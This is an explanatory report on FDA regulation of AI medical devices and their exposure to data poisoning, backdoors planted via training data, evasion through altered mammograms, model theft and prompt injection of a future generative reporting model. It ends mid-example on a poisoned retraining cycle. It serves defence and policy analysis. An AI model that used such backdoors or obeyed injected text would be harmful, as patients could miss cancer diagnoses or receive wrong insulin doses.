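# Adversarial attacks and compromised training pipelines in FDA-reviewed AI medical devices

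## AI medical devices, FDA review and the points where an attacker can act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. An AI-enabled medical device has at least one software function that uses an AI model. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) defines a model as a mathematical construct that generates a prediction or inference from new input data. Doctors and patients act on what these devices report, so a wrong output can mean a missed cancer or a dangerous drug dose. Wrong outputs often arise by accident, but an attacker can also cause them by altering the device's inputs, the model's training data, or the model itself.

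AI medical devices range from MammoScreen, which analyses mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for signs of cancer, to d-Nav, which recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes. d-Nav can run on a phone, has separate interfaces for the patient and the physician, and takes glucose readings that the patient types in or that arrive through the cloud from a linked meter or sensor (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*). A radiologist normally looks at the same mammogram as the software, but patients often use a diabetes app with no clinician watching.

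Much medical AI falls outside the FDA's authority. The Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) that Congress excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness and patient records from the legal definition of a device. Congress also excluded some programs that advise clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice.

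The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year before, with 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiology. The FDA had updated the list on 4 September (*CDRH New*, 2026); the Congressional Research Service's June figure of about 1,450 comes from an earlier version. The true number is probably higher, because FDA staff find entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of authorised devices (FDA, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). Those summaries leave out most of what a manufacturer submits, so it is also hard for outsiders to learn what security testing a company did.

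### Routes to market and the legal force of FDA documents

Before selling a moderate- or high-risk device, a manufacturer usually sends the FDA a premarket submission, a file of evidence about the device. There are three routes, and which one applies depends on the device's risk and novelty, as the FDA explains in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. A 510(k) clearance is for a low- to moderate-risk device that the manufacturer shows is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. A De Novo request is for a low- to moderate-risk device with no predicate. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. An authorised device is one that has come through any of these routes.

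Nearly all AI-enabled devices come through the 510(k) pathway. In Mesko's count, 1,553 had a 510(k) clearance, 40 a De Novo authorisation and 21 a premarket approval. Under the FDA's 2025 document, an AI-enabled device can be equivalent to a predicate without AI that has the same intended use, so long as it does not introduce different questions of safety and effectiveness. Such a predicate offers no benchmark for resistance to attacks on a model, so evidence of that resistance has to come from elsewhere in the submission.

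It is unsettled whether the FDA will always require a 510(k) for software that detects cancer on mammograms. On 1 April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology software from the requirement, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. On 16 September the FDA's log listed a new notice on exemption for computer-aided detection, diagnosis and triage devices in radiology.

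The documents on security for device manufacturers differ in legal weight. Statutes and the regulations that the FDA issues under them are binding. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, requires the maker of a "cyber device" to have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity and to submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after release. A cyber device includes software, can connect to the internet and has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The Congressional Research Service expects many AI-enabled devices to meet that definition. The FDA's regulations are in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, as the agency notes in *How to Study and Market Your Device*, and one of them sets the rules for manufacturers' quality systems.

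A final guidance, such as the FDA's general cybersecurity guidance of February 2026, records the agency's current thinking. The word "should" in it marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and the regulations. A draft guidance is weaker because the agency issues it to collect comments and has not yet adopted it. The FDA published its document on AI-enabled devices as a draft in January 2025, with "Not for Implementation" at the top of its pages.

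Manufacturers who ignore guidance still risk delay, because FDA reviewers can put a submission on hold and so have some power to ask for things that no statute spells out. Carey reports that in its April 2026 refusal, the FDA pointed to one category of detection software in which, over several years, it had placed a hold on every 510(k) it eventually cleared, each time partly because of deficiencies in performance testing methods or results.

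### One mammography device, from data collection to retraining

For software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the training pipeline is everything that produces the model, from the first images to later rounds of retraining. Different people can reach different parts of the pipeline.

**Data collection.** The company needs a large and varied set of images, which are stored in systems belonging to many separate hospitals. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) describes two options: the company can copy the images into one central repository, or it can use federated learning, in which each hospital keeps its images and trains the model on them locally. Anyone who can add or change files in a repository can attempt data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model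 misbehaves. That person could be an employee of a contributing hospital, an intruder in the company's storage or the publisher of a public dataset. In federated learning, a dishonest site could instead tamper with the model updates it sends back, and the company never sees the images behind them.

**Labelling.** Someone must mark each image as showing cancer or not. Expert labelling is expensive, and Kulkarni and colleagues say that a single reader generally assigns the label. Honest readers disagree a good deal. The same review cites a study of chest X-rays in which agreement between readers ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 depending on the finding, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A reader or labelling contractor could poison the data with only their own account and no technical skill, and a false label would look much like an ordinary difference of opinion. A second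 reader or a panel makes this harder. For mammograms, the company can also check labels against biopsy results, but only for women who had a biopsy.

**Training.** Training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the labels. Engineers usually start with a model that someone else has already trained on other images, and they use shared code libraries. An engineer on the project could tamper with training, and so could a supplier of the model or libraries, even without access to the company's network. Either could plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. For example, the model might read mammograms normally but report no cancer whenever a small mark appears in one corner. Poisoned training data can also produce a backdoor, so an attacker may need only write access to the images.

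**Testing.** The company tests the model on images that it kept out of training. Kulkarni and colleagues note that these usually come from the same source as the training images. They raise this as a problem for honest developers, because a model that does well on one hospital's data may do badly on another's. It is also a security problem, because an attacker who corrupted the source may have corrupted the test images too. Even a clean test set would not reveal a backdoor if none of its images contained the trigger. Overall accuracy can also hide missed cases. In a worked example from the same paper, a classifier gets 85 of 100 cases right but finds only 5 of the 10 abnormal ones. Cancer is rare in screening, so an attacker who made the model miss some cancers would barely change its overall accuracy. An insider who could edit the test set or the recorded results could hide the missed cancers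 directly.

**Release.** The company sends its premarket submission to the FDA and, once authorised, installs the software in hospitals or runs it on its own servers. The finished model is a file, which someone could replace or edit if they controlled the company's update system or had administrator rights on the machine hosting the software. Mitra and colleagues mention compromised configuration files as one way to change a model's parameters. This attacker does not need access to the training data, and the company's pre-release tests would not cover the altered model.

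In a hospital, a mammogram travels from the X-ray machine to an image archive, then to the software, and then to a radiologist's screen. Someone who can alter the image on the way can attempt an evasion attack, which means changing a trained model's input to make its output wrong. The altered image is called an adversarial input, and the change can be too small for a person to notice. False data injection means feeding a device fabricated readings through a connected sensor, phone, server or network. An attacker may use injection to deliver an adversarial input, but injection can also work without causing a model error. For example, an insulin app that receives a false glucose reading could correctly calculate the dose for a blood sugar level the patient does not have.

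Mitra and colleagues focus on false data injection, their broad term for malicious data that enters a device while it is in use. They make a point that is important for hospitals, which is that an attacker can reach the model's inputs through any weak device on the same network without compromising the AI-enabled device itself. They call such attacks the easiest to execute and the hardest to detect, but they offer this judgement when introducing their subject and do not present it as the result of a comparison with poisoning or backdoors.

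If a later version of the product used a generative model to draft the radiologist's report, it would be open to prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text or image content as an instruction. Text in a referral letter or in the image itself might direct the model to describe the breast as normal. The attacker would need no access to the company or the hospital's servers, only a way to put text where the model would read it. For authorised devices, this is a future threat. Mesko found no generative device on the FDA's list as of September 2026, and the Congressional Research Service had reached the same conclusion slightly more cautiously in June.

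**Retraining.** Models tend to get worse with time as hospitals buy new scanners, patient populations shift and diagnostic habits change. Kulkarni and colleagues call this model decay. To remedy it, they describe checking the model regularly against a sample that people have labelled and retraining it on recent data when performance drops. Retraining gives attackers another chance to interfere with the earlier stages. If the recent data come from hospitals that use the product, a person who can send images to the device may be able to influence its next version, which is much easier than breaking into the company. A manufacturer may retrain without a new FDA submission if the change falls within a predetermined change control plan, a plan for specified later changes that the agency authorises together with the device.

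### Wrong answers and stolen secrets

The steps described above all concern integrity, which is whether the data, the model and the answer are what they should be. Confidentiality is whether outsiders can read what they should not. A thief who copies a hospital's mammograms breaches the confidentiality of thousands of women, but their reports may all still be correct. Altering a single image before the software analyzes it can cause a missed cancer, even if the attacker takes no records.

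A loss of integrity can also be hard to notice. Harrison.ai had claimed in its petition that radiologists would readily notice changes in this kind of software that affected its safety. The FDA rejected the claim, saying that in screening mammography a physician cannot definitively tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy, Carey reports. The agency was discussing ordinary errors, but its reasoning also applies to deliberate ones. A false all-clear is even harder to detect, because a woman whose scan looks normal to both the software and the radiologist does not get a biopsy that might expose the mistake.

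Model theft threatens a device's integrity as well as the confidentiality of trade secrets, because an attacker can use the copy to develop adversarial inputs. Each attempt on the real device would pass through a hospital's systems and might leave a trace. With a stolen copy, the attacker can inspect the parameters directly, test any number of changes to an image in private, and then use only an image that has already fooled the copy. Even an imperfect imitation, built by recording the device's outputs for many inputs, can help, since an image that fools one model will sometimes fool another that does the same job.

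### Who might attack, and why

A threat model describes who might attack, what they can reach, what they know and what harm could follow. The stages above show most of what an attacker can reach. There is least evidence about motive. Mitra and colleagues tabulate weak points and possible harms, from loss of vision to death, for fifteen authorised devices, but their table does not cover who would want to cause those harms.

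Billing fraud is perhaps the most plausible motive. False claims for medical procedures are an old and well-documented crime, and a clinic that wanted an insurer to pay for unnecessary treatment might alter images until the software reported disease. The clinic would already have legitimate access to the images. It is conjecture that anyone would alter images to fool the software, since a false paper record may be enough.

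Extortion of hospitals through ransomware is also well documented. Criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment to release them. An extortionist could instead claim to have tampered with a diagnostic model, and even a bluff might work, because a hospital has no quick way to prove that a model is sound. This scenario is conjecture, and criminals may have little reason to try it, since ransomware already works and takes less skill.

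An attack meant to harm a particular patient is also conjecture. An insulin app would suit such an attack better than a mammography program, since a wrong dose acts within hours and the attacker may need only the victim's phone or account. A false mammogram result would take months or years to cause harm, and a radiologist might catch it first.

Sabotage of a competitor is the most speculative of these motives. A rival could poison a public dataset or a pretrained model that many companies use, but it would have little control over which products were affected, and its own might be among them.

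## What the FDA asks manufacturers to show about attacks on AI

The FDA mostly wants to know what an attacker could do to a device and what the manufacturer has done about it. Manufacturers do not have to establish who would attack an AI-enabled device before sending in a premarket submission, and there is little evidence on that question. The binding law, section 524B, covers cybersecurity in general terms. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance of February 2026 explains how to comply and applies to every kind of device. Only the draft guidance of January 2025 discusses attacks on AI models in any detail.

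### What section 524B requires

Section 524B, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, requires the maker of a cyber device to have a plan for vulnerabilities found after release, including a procedure for disclosing them. The maker's security processes must cover "related systems" as well as the device. The maker must release patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also supply a software bill of materials, a list of the device's software components. The section lets the FDA add requirements by regulation and exempt types of device.

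The section does not mention AI, models or training data. Whether it covers the training pipeline depends on what counts as a related system. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) lists other devices, update servers and connections to hospital networks as examples. The examples do not include the servers where a company stores its images and trains its model, but the list is open-ended, so a reviewer could reasonably treat those servers as related systems too.

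The duties apply to submissions the FDA has received since 29 March 2023, according to its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Devices authorised earlier are covered only if their makers change them in a way that requires a new submission. Some older AI-enabled devices may therefore still be in use even though their makers never filed this information.

The FDA reads the term "cyber device" broadly. It counts a device as able to connect to the internet if it can do so by any means, intended or not, and its examples include Bluetooth and a USB port that technicians use only for servicing. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device “select updates” guidance* calls this definition expansive, and McCarty (2025), in *FDA retains non-statutory definition of cyber device in final guidance*, reports that it appears to go further than the statute. Mammography software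 that receives its images over a hospital network and an insulin app on a phone would both be cyber devices even on a narrow reading.

A submission that falls short can fail at two points, the first of which is a completeness check. Won and Shapiro (2023) wrote in *It's the Law Now* that section 524B would join the FDA's "refuse to accept" checklist on 1 October 2023. Since that date, manufacturers have also had to file nearly all 510(k)s through an electronic template, and the FDA places a submission on hold if the template's cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments. This check can catch a missing threat model but will not usually show whether a submitted one is good.

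During its review, the FDA can ask for more data and ultimately refuse clearance. The 2026 guidance gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station. The software lacks the encryption to protect against a newly identified threat, and if the company's extra data were inadequate, the FDA would probably find it "not substantially equivalent" to its predicate. The agency does not give an AI example, but the same reasoning could apply. If a device has a neural network and its predicate does not, the device is exposed to attacks that the predicate never faced, and the FDA considers new vulnerabilities of this kind when it compares the two.

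Manufacturers also face legal risk after authorisation, because failing to meet the duties on secure processes and patches is a "prohibited act" under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

### The cybersecurity guidance of February 2026

The 2026 guidance describes the evidence that the FDA would like to see in a premarket submission. It does not mandate specific technical measures (law firm DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026)). The amount of evidence should grow with the risk. An unconnected thermometer needs only a limited analysis, but one that feeds readings into a system that controls treatment automatically needs much more.

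The manufacturer starts with a threat model, in which it works out what could go wrong across the whole system in which the device operates, including hospital networks and update servers. It may choose its own method if it explains the choice. It should also state its assumptions, and the FDA recommends assuming that an adversary already controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data passing over it. A company that makes mammography software should therefore assume that someone can change an image between the archive and the program. The threat model should also cover risks that enter through suppliers, manufacturing and maintenance, so a company could include a tampered pretrained model here, although the FDA does not mention that case.

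**Risk assessment.** In ordinary safety engineering, a company estimates how often a fault will occur and how much harm it will do. The FDA considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of an attack from historical data or modelling, so it asks instead about exploitability, which is how feasible it is to exploit a weakness and by what technical means. Before release, the company can assume the worst case and add protections, or it can argue for a milder estimate. It should also expect exploitability to rise over the life of the device, because a flaw that a hired tester can exploit today will probably be easier for real attackers to exploit later.

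Few attacks on medical AI models are known, but a company cannot dismiss data poisoning just because no hospital has reported a case. It has to consider exploitability, which is harder to judge for a model than for ordinary software. For an altered mammogram, exploitability depends on whether an attacker can reach the image and whether they can find a change that makes the model give a wrong result. Security engineers have long experience assessing access, but testing whether an attacker can find such a change requires experiments on the model, and the FDA's guidance does not describe any.

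**Architecture views.** These are diagrams with explanatory text that show how data, code and commands move through the system and what protects them. The FDA asks for at least four kinds:

- a global view of the device and all its connections
- a multi-patient harm view, which shows how the system defends against an attack that could hurt many people at once
- a view of how updates and patches travel from the company to the device
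- security use case views, which cover each function where a compromise could affect safety or effectiveness

The FDA's example of multi-patient harm is bedside monitors that all restart at once, leaving too few staff to watch the patients. A backdoored model would also belong in the multi-patient harm view, since every hospital that installed the same version would have the same backdoor. The update view should cover the full path from the company's server to the device, which an attacker would use to substitute a different model file.

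The FDA asks manufacturers for a software bill of materials, a list that should be machine-readable and cover the company's own code, bought-in and open-source components, and the other software on which these depend. The company should also state whether each component's supplier still maintains it and when support will end, and assess every known vulnerability in the components. If someone discovers a flaw in a shared code library, the company can use the list to quickly tell which products contain it. The list is less useful against poisoning. A pretrained model is arguably a software component, but the guidance does not classify it as one, and the FDA does not ask for a list of training datasets. Two mammography products could therefore have identical bills of materials even though one company trained its model on tampered images.

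The FDA recommends that manufacturers use testing to show that their protections exist and work. Recommended tests include automatic scans for known vulnerabilities, analysis of the code for weaknesses such as built-in passwords, and penetration testing, in which skilled testers try to break into the product. The report on a penetration test should state who did it, how independent they were of the developers, what they tested, how long they spent, which methods they used and what they found. If an outside company did the work, the FDA wants the original report. Testing should continue after release at intervals that reflect the risk, for example once a year.

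The list of tests includes "robustness" alongside malformed and unexpected inputs. Here the term refers to whether software copes with bad data, for example by rejecting a damaged file without crashing. Adversarial robustness instead refers to whether a model still gives the right answer when attacked with a valid file.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to plan for vulnerabilities found after a device is on the market. The company should say who is responsible, which sources it will monitor, how quickly it can develop and distribute patches, and how it will tell customers. It should also track what share of known vulnerabilities it has fixed and how long the fixes took. The FDA's suggested sources include outside researchers, suppliers and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. A coding flaw often has a clear repair, but if a model contains a backdoor, the company may have to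 find the bad data, retrain the model and validate it again. The guidance does not discuss how the patching timetables would apply to such a repair.

An appendix recommends that devices check that data came from a trusted source and was not altered in transit, and that they refuse updates without a valid cryptographic signature. The FDA cautions that these checks verify the integrity of data but "do not verify data validity", a limitation that is important for AI. If a hospital employee alters a mammogram before the archive signs it, the signature will still be genuine. The agency therefore also recommends checking that incoming values lie within safe limits. That could stop an insulin app from accepting an impossible glucose reading, but a false reading within the normal range would pass.

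### How the guidance has changed, and what it says about AI

The FDA issued the first version of the current guidance in September 2023 to replace one from 2014. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023) already recommended threat modelling, a bill of materials, architecture views and testing. It mentioned section 524B, which was then new, but had no separate section on cyber devices. The 2025 version, which the agency announced in the Federal Register (2025) on 27 June, added one. That section contains the broad reading of internet connection and advice on the documents that each duty in the statute calls for.

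The February 2026 revision mainly updated the guidance to match new rules on manufacturers' quality systems, which are based on the international standard ISO 13485 and had taken effect the day before the revision was issued. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* that the FDA replaced references to the old rules with references to the new ones and removed a long passage quoting the old requirements. The agency used a procedure for minor changes and clarifications.

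None of these revisions added advice on attacking or defending models, and the FDA's final cybersecurity guidance has no advice on adversarial inputs or poisoned training data. In 2023, the FDA wrote that its general security objectives applied to devices containing "artificial intelligence and machine learning (AI/ML)". In 2026, it shortened this to "artificial intelligence (AI)", which is the only mention of AI in the 60-page document. The term "machine learning" no longer appears. The change probably has no practical effect, since the objectives still apply to AI-enabled devices.

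One passage could make it less likely that anyone will look for poisoning. When a manufacturer changes a cyber device and has to file again, it can send less security information if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. The FDA lists as an example "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity". Taken literally, this covers a model that the company has retrained on new images, because retraining changes only the model's parameters and not the program around it. Yet new training images give an attacker one of the best opportunities to poison the model. For such a change, the company can refer to its earlier vulnerability plan, say whether any critical vulnerabilities remain and which ones it has fixed since the last authorisation, and send an up-to-date bill of materials. The FDA may have been thinking of conventional algorithms when it wrote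 this. It also says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer could still ask about the new data.

### The January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices has a cybersecurity section of about three pages. The section is meant to supplement the agency's general cybersecurity guidance, and it refers to the 2023 version, which the agency has since replaced twice. It gives seven examples of AI risks that an attacker could cause or worsen. The table lists them with the controls the FDA suggests.

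| Risk | What an attacker might do | Controls the FDA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Inject fake or maliciously modified data | Validate, authenticate and clean the data; look for anomalies; check integrity, for example with cryptographic hashes; use adversarial training |
| Model inversion or stealing | Use forged or altered data to infer details of a model or copy it | No separate list; watermarking appears among the controls for forged data |
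| Model evasion | Craft or modify inputs so that the model misclassifies them | Adversarial training; strict checks that inputs fit expected patterns |
| Data leakage | Gain access to sensitive data used in training or operation | Access controls; encryption; removal of identifying details |
| Overfitting | Deliberately overfit the model, so that it adapts badly to modified patient data | Differential privacy; secure multi-party computation; data authentication and integrity protection; watermarking; continuous performance monitoring |
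| Model bias | Manipulate training data, exploit known biases, plant backdoors or build on a biased pretrained model | The same as for overfitting |
| Performance drift | Shift the input data slightly over time, so that performance declines | No separate list; continuous monitoring appears among the controls for forged data |

The risk categories overlap. Overfitting normally means that a model has learned its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Developers often cause it by accident, but an attacker could also cause it by poisoning the data, which is another risk on the list. Backdoors appear only under model bias, as a way to "trigger biased behaviors". A backdoor that made a mammography model miss cancers in all women equally would fit that description poorly, but it would still be data poisoning if the attacker had planted it through the training images.

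The suggested controls address some threats more directly than others. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel of an image produces a different code. If a company stores the hash when an image arrives, it can later detect changes to the file. But it can't use the hash to detect that an image was false on arrival or that a reader labelled it wrongly. Anomaly detection could catch some of those cases if the bad examples look unusual.

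Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a model, usually by adding random noise during training. It is mainly meant to protect patients' privacy, but it can also weaken the effect of a few poisoned images. The FDA notes that differential privacy may reduce accuracy and asks manufacturers to explain how they have handled this. Secure multi-party computation lets several hospitals train a model together without showing one another their data. This protects privacy but may make poisoned images harder to find, because nobody can inspect all the data. Watermarking embeds a hidden mark that helps a company prove it owns a model, and it is hard to see how this would prevent overfitting or bias.

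The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict input checks as defenses against evasion. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists similar attacks. The FDA warns that this can make the model less accurate and asks companies to explain how they managed the trade-off. Strict input checks would stop a file in the wrong format or an image of the wrong size, but not a carefully made adversarial mammogram, which would have the right format and size and look like a mammogram.

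### Minimum tests

In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to add to their usual security documents. They should extend the threat model, risk assessment, risk management report and labelling to cover any issues specific to AI. They should also provide at least one security use case view that covers the AI functions, and describe their protections against data leaks. Finally, they should explain how their security testing is "appropriate to address the risks associated with the model". That testing should include at least fuzz testing (testing with malformed inputs) and penetration testing.

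In fuzz testing, a program sends a device large numbers of broken or unexpected inputs to check whether the device handles them properly. A tester might send mammography software an image file with missing data, an impossible size or text where there should be numbers. This is useful because software that crashes or behaves strangely may give an attacker a way in. But testers learn little from it about evasion attacks, which rely on valid files. In an evasion attack, the software accepts the altered image and processes it normally but gives a wrong answer.

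In the draft, the FDA does not ask that penetration testing include an attempt to fool the model, so whether it does depends on the scope that the company agrees with the testers. A team could test only the login system, the network connections and the update server, and still truthfully report that it had completed a penetration test of an AI-enabled device.

The minimum tests therefore do not include a test of adversarial robustness. The FDA does not specify which attacks a company should try, how large a change to an image it should consider, or how accurate the model should remain under attack. For poisoning, the FDA does not require a search for backdoors, and there is no agreed measure of how much tampering the pipeline should withstand.

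Even so, a reviewer has some basis for asking for more. A manufacturer has to explain why its testing suits the risks of its model, and evasion is one of the risks the FDA names. A manufacturer that hasn't tested for evasion would struggle to give a convincing explanation. A company that uses adversarial training should also explain the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, which seems to require measuring both.

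In the draft's section on validation, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess, where the risk justifies it, how well a model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data". The obvious examples are a new scanner or a different group of patients. In the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA tells manufacturers to treat the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a reasonably foreseeable type of failure. Together, the two passages could also support a request for adversarial testing, but the FDA does not connect them in either document.

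### Data handling and monitoring

Other parts of the draft would make some attacks harder, although the FDA wrote them mostly to address honest mistakes. Its recommendations on data management include secure storage, version control (a record of each change to the data) and sequestered test data, which the company keeps apart from the development data. For validation, the FDA asks companies to describe, where this applies, how they hide the test data from the people who build the model. It says this is to prevent "opportunistic tweaking" and bias in the study. The separation would also make it harder for a dishonest engineer to tune a tampered model until it passed, but it would not protect against tampering at a source that supplies both the development and test images.

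The draft also describes plans for monitoring a device's performance after release. The FDA says these plans may include checks for corrupted input data, such as missing values, duplicate records and data of the wrong type. These are typical signs of an accidental fault, and a deliberate attack might leave none of them. Monitoring could still reveal a sudden change in how often the software reported cancer.

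The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) unless the rules for that type of device call for one. It may set such a rule when it grants a De Novo request, and it may make monitoring a condition of premarket approval. Nearly all AI-enabled devices come through the 510(k) pathway, so this leaves a large gap. The gap matters because continuous monitoring is the suggested control that best fits performance drift, one of the seven listed risks.

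Many protections against poisoning of training data, such as rules on who can edit labels, belong to a manufacturer's quality system. The FDA generally does not assess whether that system complies with the regulations when it reviews a 510(k). It can look at parts of the system if needed and inspect the company separately, but a reviewer may clear a device without seeing how the company controlled access to its training images.

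### Status of the draft

The FDA issued the draft on 7 January 2025 and asked for comments within 90 days of the official notice. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a list of planned documents from the FDA's device centre, put the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* on 2 October that it was still unfinished but had moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The agency was accepting feedback on the new list until 30 November.

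A place on a priority list does not guarantee publication on time. One of the seven final documents on the new lists was held over from the year before, according to Taylor. The FDA may also change the draft before adopting it, so the list of minimum tests could grow or disappear. Until then, manufacturers can use the draft only as a sign of what reviewers may ask.

### Flexible recommendations or a common measure

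The FDA has good reasons not to set a fixed pass mark. Attack methods change quickly, and a model that resists today's standard attack may fail against next year's. Different devices also need different tests. An evasion test for mammograms would involve small changes to pixels, but the main concern for an insulin app would be false glucose readings, where a limit on pixel changes would not apply. A fixed test might also encourage companies to train their models to pass it without making them safer in general. The FDA usually lets manufacturers choose and justify their own methods, and it notes in its 2026 guidance that no device can be completely secure.

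Companies also have a practical reason to follow non-binding advice, since reviewers can put a submission on hold. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) says the recommendations are voluntary but tells companies to check that their practices meet the FDA's expectations. A small firm could worry more about a delay of several months than about a distant chance of prosecution.

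This flexibility may make results impossible to compare. Suppose one company reports that its model kept 90 percent accuracy on altered mammograms, and a competitor reports 60 percent. The first company may have assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model, while the second gave its testers a full copy and let them make larger changes to the images. The second model could easily be more robust. A reviewer who received both files would have no standard for judging which model was more robust, and the companies could not know in advance what would satisfy the reviewer. The problem is worse for 510(k)s, which depend on comparison with an earlier device.

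The FDA could reduce this problem without setting a pass mark. It already asks for penetration test reports to state the scope, duration, methods and findings, and it could ask for the same kind of report on adversarial testing. A company would state which attacks it tried, what it assumed the attacker knew, how much it allowed the inputs to change and how accurate the model remained. Reviewers could at least compare results from similar tests, and after a few years the agency would have evidence for choosing a threshold for a particular type of device. If it wanted binding rules, it could set them by regulation under section 524B or as special requirements for a type of device. The need for flexibility is a strong argument against a universal pass mark, but it does not really explain why the minimum tests include no attack on the model.

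### The mammography file

If the maker of the mammography software followed both the 2026 guidance and the draft, its submission would contain a good deal about poisoning. The threat model would cover the supplier of the pretrained model and anyone who could alter the images or labels, including staff at contributing hospitals and labelling contractors. In the risk assessment, the company would assess how easily each could carry out an attack and what harm might follow, without estimating how often attacks happen. It would describe its access controls, its checks on incoming data and how it kept the test images away from the developers, and it might explain that it stores a hash of every image. The multi-patient harm view could show what would happen if a tampered model reached every customer, and the update view would show how the software checks that a new model file is genuine.

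The file would probably contain less about whether these measures had worked. The company might report that it had found no anomalies in its training images, but the FDA does not ask it to test its checks by planting false images or labels. The company also would not have to search the finished model for backdoors, which accuracy tests on ordinary mammograms would miss.

For evasion attacks, the threat model would assume a hostile hospital network. The company would describe how the software verifies that an image came from the archive unchanged, and include results from fuzz and penetration tests. If it had used adversarial training, it would explain any loss of accuracy on normal images. It could also supply test results on deliberately altered mammograms, but it would choose the attacks and decide what results were acceptable.

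If the company left those results out, a reviewer could ask for them, arguing that the company had not shown its testing was appropriate for the model. The company could reply that it had done both minimum tests and that the request for more was only in a draft document. It might still run the experiment, since arguing could take longer.

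## FDA review of devices that are retrained or built on generative models

An FDA submission for a mammography device describes one version of its model, and retraining changes that model after FDA reviewers finish their review. A company may also build a generative device on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that usually comes from another company. The device maker may not know what data the foundation model was trained on, and the supplier may change the model while patients are using the device.

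The FDA has an established procedure for retraining, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which it authorises together with the device. For devices built on generative models, it has published a discussion paper with 26 questions but no policy.

### Retraining under a predetermined change control plan

The first PCCPs appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That authority is now in section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's current guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices dates from August 2025, and it recommends that a plan contain:

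- a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and explains whether every customer will get the same version
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the company will make, test and release each change
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks

The changes must keep the device within its intended use and should be specific enough to test, which rules out a general promise to improve the model. Retraining on new mammograms to improve detection with a new make of scanner could qualify.

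Most of the protection against poisoning would have to come from the modification protocol. In it, the company explains how it will collect, label, store and control new data, and how it will keep test data away from the people training the model. It states which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining. It also sets performance tests and acceptance criteria in advance, and it should not release a version that fails them. The company also describes how it will deliver updates to users and monitor performance afterwards.

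The FDA wrote these recommendations mainly with honest errors and biased data in mind, and they include no test for poisoned data or adversarial robustness. The maker of a cyber device still has its duties under section 524B after an update, but the FDA sees less of the evidence if the update is made under a PCCP. A company that has to file again for a retrained model sends the FDA at least a short update on security. Under a PCCP, the company records the change in its own quality system and files nothing before release, so FDA staff may first see the details at an inspection.

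Section 515C lets the FDA set performance requirements for changes made under a predetermined change control plan. If a reviewer persuaded the company to add a check for poisoning to the plan before authorisation, the company would have to run that check in every later retraining cycle.

### One retraining cycle with poisoned data

Suppose the mammography company's plan allows it to retrain once a year on images from its customers. Each new version must find at least 88 percent of the cancers in a test set that contains 200 of them, all from hospitals that supply no training images. The current version finds 90 percent. This year the company collects 20,000 images from 20 hospitals, and an employee at one hospital has tampered with some of them. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

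When the images arrive, the company checks their source and format and removes duplicates. These checks would stop crude fakes and an outsider who sent files under a false name, but not the employee, whose hospital is an approved source.

The employee is easier to catch at the labelling stage. If they send in cancers marked as normal, a second reader or a comparison with biopsy results should catch many of them. The plan has to say how the company decides on the correct label, so a reviewer can see in advance whether the company relies on the hospital's labels. During training, the fixed method would make it harder for an engineer to slip in a different pretrained model, but it would do nothing about the employee's images.

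The result of the performance test depends on what the employee was trying to do:

- If they mislabelled so many cancers that the new model finds only 160 of the 200, it scores 80 percent and fails. The company keeps the old version and looks for the cause.
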